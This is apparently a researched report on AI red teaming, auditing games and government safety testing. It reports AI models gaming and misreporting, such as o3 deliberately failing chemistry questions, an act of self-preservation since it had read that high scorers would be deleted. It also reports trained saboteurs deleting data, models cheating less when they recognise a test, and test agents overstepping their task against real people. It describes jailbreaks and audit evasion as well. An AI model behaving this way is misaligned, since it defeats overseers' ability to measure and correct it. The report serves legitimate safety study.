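Rules narrowed some of the work further. One outside expert received a government-compiled list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tested whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would notice only the worst. A red team at such a company could change a decision only by finding a problem bad enough to draw regulators' attention.

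Working closely with developers also limited what testers tried. One participant said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for bugs along the same lines and became less creative. A manager told another tester to avoid any attack already documented online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed it. Pentagon testers repeatedly got in through flaws that earlier teams had reported, which suggests that this assumption is a poor one.

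The work was also emotionally hard on the testers, most of whom got no formal psychological support from their employers. At one company, managers gradually moved women into testing for AI-generated pornography after men had complained or left.

Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development and basing it on research into the people who will use the product. The late timing and the pressure from managers strongly support the first recommendation. But interviews cannot show how often such pressure occurs or what share of findings companies fix. The participants were few and mostly inexperienced, and all worked in China, where official lists of banned terms shape part of the job. Their accounts show some ways an in-house team can fail, but they are weak evidence of how common these failures are at developers of frontier models.

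### Testing time at OpenAI

Pressure to release can also shorten a test. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its most powerful models from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some testers of o3, a later model, had less than a week before its planned launch. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

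OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. It said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

Both accounts could be true. An automated system can run thousands of known attacks overnight, but people may still need time to think of new ones. Suppose testers work at a steady rate and have a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw within 60 days. Their chance is about 88% in 180 days (1 − 0.5³) and about 8% in seven days (1 − 0.5^(7/60)). To have an 88% chance in seven days, they would have to work about 26 times as fast. Automation might achieve that for a familiar type of attack, but this seems much less likely for a capability nobody has thought to test.

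The number of days a test lasts is therefore a poor measure by itself. A company that shortens its tests could support its claim of greater efficiency by showing that the shorter tests find as many known flaws as the longer ones did.

### The DEF CON contests

Public contests, by contrast, involve many testers but give each one very little time. In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas hosted a White House-backed event that Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever held. According to the organisers, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models from different developers. Each session lasted 50 minutes, so participants averaged about eight conversations of roughly six minutes each.

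Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or state something false as fact. They scored points when judges accepted a conversation as a success. The contest was easy to join and brought in people companies would not have hired. But it rewarded participants for finding an example of a failure and did not measure how often the failure would recur.

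The time limit also affected what people looked for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that crowds of testers with limited time tended to focus on risks where attacks were easy, and could leave harder ones untested. The organisers later published an analysis and data from the contest, but there is little public evidence of which flaws the developers fixed, so a participant who broke a model in 2023 had no sure way to learn whether the same attack would work a month later.

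CSET (2024) describes the 2024 contest as "less flashy and more procedural". Everyone tested the same model, using an open-source tool built by the UK's AI Safety Institute, and wrote formal reports of flaws. The organisers defined a flaw as any behaviour that significantly violated the model card, which describes how the model and its safeguards are supposed to behave. Participants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

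The statistical requirement matters because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If a prompt produces a bad answer 5% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A screenshot of that answer wouldn't show whether the failure happens occasionally or every time, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to fix first.

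When the model card is the standard, a vague card makes violations hard to prove, and a developer who promises little will have few flaws by definition. Rigour also made the contest more work to run, as judges spent the whole weekend evaluating the reports by hand. CSET considered the new format a step in the right direction, and one of its researchers won the contest.

### The charge of security theater

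In 2024, Feffer and colleagues raised the charge of "security theater" against AI red teaming. They objected to treating it as an answer to every worry about safety when nobody agrees on what it involves or what should follow from it. They accepted that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors, but thought the public talk about it did more to reassure regulators than to solve a problem.

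Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers and examined public accounts of six exercises: the 2023 DEF CON contest and tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, including some that more systematic methods had apparently missed. Only three led to the publication of specific examples, including a full set of 38,961 attacks released so that others could test their own models. None of the accounts gave the complete cost. Developers often gave no details of their repairs, and there was no standard way to report improvement, so Feffer and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks.

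None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release a model, but this is weaker evidence against them than it may seem. If each exercise independently had a 20% chance of stopping a release, the chance that none of the six would do so is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The DEF CON contest tested existing models, so it was unlikely to stop a launch. Testers worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for six or seven months before release, which gave the developers time to make repairs, and a repaired model may no longer need to be held back. The lack of information about repairs is a more serious problem, because outsiders need it to tell whether a test succeeded or was only a formality.

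Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for organisers of red-teaming exercises. Before the exercise, organisers should say which model version they are testing, what threat they have in mind and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, they should say who is in charge of fixing the problems, how the fixes will be checked and who may read the report.

Microsoft's 2026 documents answer some of these questions. They set out risk levels in advance, require a new assessment after safeguards are added, and name the board committee and executive council that oversee the work. They also require evaluators to state their assumptions and any doubts about their methods. But the figures Microsoft puts first are counts of operations and reviews, which would be the same whether or not the testing had changed anything. Calling Microsoft's procedures theater now seems too harsh, though the criticism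 still has some force against using such totals as evidence of safety.

An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer has an interest in going ahead. An external team may be more willing to recommend it, but often lacks the power to make it happen. This problem, identified in 2024, has no procedural fix, but Feffer and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of team and disclosing in some way what the testers recommended and what the company did.

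### Why companies still need their own teams

In-house testers have advantages that outsiders would find hard to match. They can examine a model during training, when it is easier to change. They can ask engineers how a product connects to other systems, which they would need to know to find something like the outdated video software. When they find a flaw, they can show it to the developers the same day without negotiating over confidentiality. They can also test successive versions and learn from what went wrong in earlier ones.

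Many of these advantages come from access, and a company could in principle give outsiders much of the same access. Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in-house. But no outside organisation could cover thousands of product releases a year, and a company that relied on outsiders would discover many problems too late. Whether in-house testing is enough depends on the decision it has to support. A competent internal team that works directly with the developers may be enough for an ordinary product feature. When a failure could harm people far outside the company, a judgement made entirely by its employees is harder to accept.

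### Outsiders whom nobody appointed

Some people find flaws in AI models without being invited to test them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that AI companies make it too hard for these people to report the flaws. A company's terms of service may forbid the probing that safety research requires, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Many companies also lack a clear channel for reporting flaws that are not conventional security bugs. As a result, some researchers stay silent, tell only one company or publish on social media.

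Under the proposal, researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and write standardised reports detailed enough for a company to reproduce and rank each flaw. Companies would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected, since an attack that works on one company's model often works on others.

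Software security has used similar arrangements for decades, and Microsoft made the same comparison when it announced its alliance. The analogy is imperfect because it is usually clear whether a software bug lets an intruder in, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Reports in the 2024 DEF CON contest partly addressed this problem by measuring behaviour against a written standard and showing how often the failure occurred.

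Legal protection would give outsiders independence, in one respect more than any appointed red team has, because no company would choose their targets. They would still lack access to unreleased models, so they would find most flaws only after the public was exposed. Nobody would be obliged to fix those flaws, and more reports would mean more work for the people who sort them. Microsoft's Security Response Center already handled over 11,000 submissions in 2025. Each report would also need a named person to deal with it, as did the airport vulnerabilities that went months without anyone responsible for them.

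## How much access matters: experiments with planted flaws in AI models

When auditors find nothing wrong with an AI model, usually nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditors missed something. Researchers have tackled this by deliberately training a flaw into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can use these exercises, called auditing games, to measure how good an audit is and to compare auditors who have different access.

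These games test the auditors, so researchers usually call the auditors the blue team and the people who plant the flaw the red team. Some games include models without a planted flaw, because auditors could otherwise get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous.

### The hidden-objective game

Many later games follow one that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Its planted flaw involved reward models, which score an AI model's answers during training in place of human judgement. Reward models can have biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. An AI model that learns to exploit these biases gets high scores without giving better answers.

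*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained the objective into their model. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. They then trained it to exploit the biases without revealing that it was doing so, and finally to resist questions designed to expose the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built their own version with an openly available model, but left five biases out of the second stage. Their model exploited those five as well, although it had only seen descriptions of them. This suggests that the training produced a general objective rather than a list of habits.

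Four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing what the flaw was, and three found it. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and it failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the teams' techniques as behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what a model's internal computations represent. It concludes that success relied heavily on having samples of the training data.

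The data mattered because the invented documents in it spelled out the biases. A team that noticed chocolate in an odd recipe could search the data for an explanation. The team without the data could notice the same habit but had little to connect it with the others, and training had made the model unlikely to reveal the reason. That team might still have succeeded. Marks and colleagues reported that two unusual ways of prompting the model drew out information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, though neither worked on the rebuilt model.

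The losing team lacked both the model's weights and its training data, so the game cannot separate their effects, though the result is often cited as evidence for white-box access. Casper and colleagues count training data as part of outside-the-box access. The game also involved only one model, four teams and one type of flaw. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access still had a one in four chance of being that team. A flaw that arises by accident may also leave no document explaining it.

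### Repeating the game with AI auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the hidden-objective game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Data search and interpretability were both key to winning, which fits the experience of the human teams. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, so the success rates may overstate its ability.

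A larger experiment found less benefit from looking inside the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective additional tool was a black-box one, in which a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts. It raised the success rate to 58%. White-box tools increased success on one group of models from about 40% to 47%, but did little for others. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's internal state towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22%.

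*AuditBench* is good evidence that more access doesn't always help, but weaker evidence that people should do without white-box access. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model that sometimes underused its tools or failed to form a hypothesis from the results. A human expert might have done better. The model also had no tool for searching the training data, which had mattered so much in the earlier game.

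Other experiments suggest that the value of access depends on the flaw. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a set of black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty, even when the auditors knew the circumstances that would trigger it. Detection rose only modestly when they also knew whom the model favoured. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An AI auditor found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Black-box auditing worked best on models whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79).

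In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) separately varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. They simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors. More queries and computing power helped more than access to internals in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response for the model's real one. The first level of access to internals gave most of the benefit in detecting lies by four large language models, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

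### Models trained to underperform or sabotage

Sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could, can make a dangerous capability look absent. This has happened in a model that wasn't trained to do it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 worked out the correct answers to chemistry questions but deliberately submitted a failing score after reading a note that high-scoring models would be deleted.

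*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, so the researchers could confirm that the models had the hidden ability. Three other models had strange habits but were not sandbagging. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three benign models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for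 each model.

White-box readings of the models' internals gave better evidence than black-box methods, but they were not enough here because they also raised false alarms on benign models. Fine-tuning was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. That may be enough for a test of dangerous capabilities, because the testers mainly need to know what the model can do.

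Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, are too few to give reliable detection rates. Their red team also tried to fool the auditors, so sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to find.

Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and correctly identified all five models without needing white-box tools.

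The automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of those summaries. People can lose findings in a similar way, as the Air Force red team commander did when he left 14 of 28 findings out of his report.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

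An audit is useful only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can change how the model behaves even when auditors have plenty of access.

Airport security had a similar problem, since screeners sometimes knew of a test in advance or may have recognised the testers. Airports could at least keep a test secret, but an AI model may recognise one without warning from clues in the test itself, such as an implausible emergency or an obviously artificial set of files.

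Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. O'Brien reports UK AI Security Institute results on how often one model recognised a test and how often it mentioned this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) compares awareness in a model's written reasoning with awareness found in its internals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a stricter measure that counts a transcript only if internal evidence links awareness to something the model chose to do.

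| Measure | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real transcript (guessing gives 50%) | 12 models | 76% to 89% | Li and colleagues |
| Tests correctly identified | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80%, up from 72% for its predecessor | O’Brien |
| Interactions in which the model disclosed awareness | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3%, down from 11% | O’Brien |
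| Awareness in written reasoning | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% | Apollo Research |
| Awareness found only in internals | Claude Mythos Preview | 6.5% | Apollo Research |
| Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43%, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models | cheema |

The percentages measure different things, so comparing rows would be misleading. Opus 4.6 recognised more tests than its predecessor but mentioned it less, which shows why reading a model's reasoning is not enough. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

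Recognising a test can change what a model does, but doesn't always. When Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning, removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an even larger effect in one test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative.

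OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real use, which means that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its performance if the description was right and harmed it if the description was wrong. This may help explain the Fable result, because the added sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured.

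The worst case is a model that hides a flaw whenever it recognises a test. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a serious flaw was 30%, and a clean result from testers who catch 90% of such flaws lowered it to about 4%. If the model recognises the audit 80% of the time and always hides the flaw when it does, the auditors' chance of finding it falls to 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw after a clean audit is then

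0.3 × 0.82 / (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7), or about 26%.

The auditors' skill has hardly mattered. Most models probably come nowhere near this worst case, but an auditor who cannot measure how awareness of being tested affects behaviour cannot tell whether a given model does. One outside evaluator has already declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason, which was more useful than a clean report would have been. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model so often mentioned being tested.

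### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor instructions, tool descriptions and code from real products. They showed an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. The judge mistook the test for real use in 32.8% of pairs, up from 4.6% without these materials. Random guessing would give about 50%. The tested model cheated about as often as before. The materials helped much less when the scenario itself was dramatic, such as one in which the model could prevent its own shutdown.

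Another proposal is to keep descriptions of tests and oversight methods out of the data used to train potentially dangerous models. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues that this is technically feasible but acknowledges that the case for it rests largely on intuition and that more experiments are needed.

With white-box access, researchers can suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Airport security has no equivalent, because an airport can't make its screeners forget a warning. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. cheema complains that the company's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed that model's behaviour, or in which direction.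 Readers need that information to decide how far to trust the rest of the assessment.

### The argument for white-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits, mainly for reasons other than evaluation awareness. They pointed out that black-box testing cannot rule out a failure because nobody can try every possible input. They also warned that a developer who knew the test questions could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

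Casper and colleagues gave the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their political views. A black-box auditor could only collect conversations and look for flattery. A white-box auditor could also check whether the model's internals distinguished conservative users from liberal ones. If they did not, that would be stronger evidence that the model would not tailor its answers to a user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the methods for such checks were imperfect. Some of their best evidence for white-box attacks came from image-recognition systems, and the auditing games had not yet taken place.

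Apollo Research made a narrower argument in May 2026, about models that might deceive people or escape their control. If a model can recognise a test without saying so, black-box evaluators can neither measure this nor correct for it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the model's unedited written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards and permission to fine-tune the model. It also asks for access to activations, the internal values a model computes as it produces an answer. If a company suppresses a model's awareness of being tested in its own evaluations, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

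Apollo evaluates models for the leading AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Still, its principle that outsiders should normally have the same kinds of access as in-house testers seems sound, because if a company needs a tool to trust its own results, anyone checking those results probably needs it too.

The evidence supports Apollo's position for evaluation awareness and some hidden aims. For more visible flaws, *AuditBench* suggests that a good black-box method may work better than current white-box tools. The case for sharing training data and allowing fine-tuning is at least as strong as the case for sharing activations. Auditors also need time, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks. The auditors in the sandbagging game did badly even with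 240 person-hours.

### The risk of leaks and theft

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private data. A thief who copied a model's weights could also run it without the developer's safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists threats ranging from an evaluator who carelessly stores a password to a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the evaluator's systems. Black-box access carries risks too, because outsiders can use a model's answers to imitate it or recover some of its training data.

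Auditors can do much white-box work without having a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe keeping the model on the developer's servers while auditors run their analyses remotely. Alternatively, auditors could develop tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Remote access still carries some risk, since certain combinations of internal values could allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Without one, a company could refuse any inconvenient test on security grounds.

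Homomorphic encryption, a technical protection that allows calculations on data without decrypting it, was far from practical for modern language models when Tlaie and Farrell reviewed it. They thought secure hardware that hides a computation from the machine's operator was more promising, but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters.

Auditors can also work at the company's offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean rooms", which are isolated environments for examining sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, as more than 300 international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the most secure option, but think governments would resist compulsory visits by foreign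 inspectors unless there were a global authority for AI. Voluntary visits do not face that resistance.

Contracts can add confidentiality clauses with penalties, limits on the scope of the work and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Tlaie and Farrell say that these must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of a leak from an auditor to roughly that from an employee, and point out that AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. The comparison is fair, although auditors increase the number of people with access.

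If a company still refuses to share a model's internals, Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could negotiate for more queries or computing power instead. Their experiments indicate that this would be a reasonable trade in an audit for unequal treatment, but a poor one when auditors suspect the company of replacing the model's responses with false ones.

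## Government institutes testing AI safeguards before and after release

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let British and American government testers attack the safeguards on their AI models, and gave the testers unreleased defences and internal documents. The testers found serious weaknesses, and the companies fixed at least some of them, including two within a day. Both companies took part voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from the British testers, who lost their early access for 17 days.

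### Two institutes without legal powers

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to that department's ministers. AISI's American counterpart in 2025 was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute.

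AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and only legislation could change that. CAISI's agreements were voluntary too. Either institute could report a weakness to the company, inform its own government or publish what it found, but neither could order a fix or stop a release.

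The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, presents independent testing as a check on companies' claims and a way to help them improve. AISI did not set out to certify models as safe, and the paper says the science is too young for that. It also says that rigorous testing before a launch is difficult. A quick automated assessment takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while a thorough one with full expert red teaming can take several weeks.

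### AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its users, and the August release of the GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this as ongoing work not tied to any one launch.

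OpenAI gave the testers its internal rules on biological misuse, prototypes of its safeguards, and "helpful-only" models with some protections removed. They could also read the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI switched off particular defences so that AISI could test others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

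The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past safeguards on many different harmful requests. After AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change parts of the product, correct how it enforced its policies and retrain some classifiers that detect dangerous content. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it exposed places where harmful content could pass unchecked. OpenAI does not say how many of the reported weaknesses it fixed or how long the repairs took.

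AISI could still develop universal attacks at the end, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off many warning flags. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

The flags matter because the banning system would be switched on for a real attacker. If each flagged attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban, someone who needs 50 flagged attempts to perfect an attack has a 92% chance of losing the account before finishing (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But an attacker with many accounts could continue after a ban, and one who got a finished attack from someone else would trigger far fewer flags.

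### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI staff understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a weakness in the AI itself, and the full attack worked about half the time.

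OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, whereas the Air Force's red team had seen a headquarters in Kansas take ten months to make a repair. But OpenAI does not mention a retest, and one failed attempt to repeat the attack would have been weak evidence that the repair worked. Even if a repair had done nothing, a single attempt would have failed half the time. Ten attempts would all have failed only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰).

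### Both institutes at Anthropic

Over about a year, both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. They attacked several versions before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept testing afterward. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access much like what OpenAI gave. The testers received models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked.

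Testers could first develop an attack on the unprotected models, then adapt it to stronger and stronger defences. These models also let them measure how harmful the answers were, which is the comparison CSET's workshop recommended for tests of safeguards.

Anthropic describes several types of weakness, many of which let testers get disguised harmful content past the classifiers. It patched some of them. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. This redesign is probably the best evidence that the testing changed a decision, because a redesign takes far more work than a patch. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using another universal jailbreak to improve its defences.

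| | AISI at OpenAI | CAISI at OpenAI | Both institutes at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May to August 2025 | July 2025 | About a year, to September 2025 |
| Weaknesses | More than a dozen reports | Two | Several types, no total given |
| Time to repair | Not given | One business day | Not given |
| Retest | Yes, in repeated rounds | Not mentioned | Later versions tested, but unclear for individual repairs |

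Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which published their accounts on the same day. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that refers readers to those accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published about two weeks later, does the same. Neither lists the weaknesses or assesses the repairs. The institutes would presumably not have endorsed accounts they knew to be false, but the companies decided what to include and were unlikely to mention reports they had neglected in an announcement about successful cooperation.

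### Why repeated rounds reveal more

A single test before launch cannot show whether the repairs work, because the company makes them after the test. Suppose a safeguard has 100 weaknesses, testers find 40% of those that remain in each round, and three-quarters of the repairs succeed. After one round, the company has repaired 40 weaknesses but removed only 30, and without another test it cannot tell which ten repairs failed. If the testers return, they find 28 of the remaining 70. After four rounds of testing and repair, 24 weaknesses are left.

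The number of weaknesses found also falls with each round, from 40 to 28, then 20, then 14, which gives the company some idea of how many remain. Real testers tend to find the easy weaknesses first, so a falling count may make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

The testers also have to change their attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in October 2025 that defences which had passed fixed tests often failed against attackers who adapted to them. In one repair, OpenAI improved its monitoring using jailbreaks that AISI had found, then measured the improvement against the same jailbreaks. Such a test is useful for checking that old attacks no longer work, but it provides little evidence about new ones. Testing against those requires someone who knows about the repair to try to get around it, as AISI did when it returned for another round.

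Products also change after release. *Early lessons* recommends testing again when a developer makes a significant change, such as connecting a model to web search, or when outsiders discover new ways to draw out the model's abilities. Testing that ended at launch would have missed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

Testers who have spent months helping to improve a safeguard may find it harder to say that it is still not good enough. The Defense Science Board saw the same risk in close contact between red and blue teams, and Anthropic was in touch with the testers every day during critical periods. Neither company's account mentions an institute advising for or against a release, so the accounts don't show how either side would have handled such advice.

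### Britain's access in 2026

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite AISI's parent department as saying that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. The institute has also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Strong safeguards on closed models may delay misuse by only a few months, at least for hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) recently published a comparison of the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A company can watch for misuse on its own servers and ban the people responsible, but nobody can do that to someone running a downloaded model.

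In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a safety failure in one of its own hacking tests, in which AI agents had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their assigned task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed their design. Most testing could then resume. AISI had promised all three changes when it disclosed the incident, so outsiders could check its progress against a public commitment.

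In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. *Politico* then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with AISI until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told *Politico* that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

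The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the administration had dropped the request. By then the public had been using the September models for almost three weeks. If the companies had complied, AISI had lost its chance to find weaknesses in those models before release, even if neither it nor the companies had done anything wrong.

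### American testing moves towards the White House

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering research and evaluations before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary. Testing was to take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This lets testers use secret knowledge of how hostile states operate, but makes their results harder to publish.

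An executive order followed on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. According to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, the order disclaims any authority to require licences or approval.

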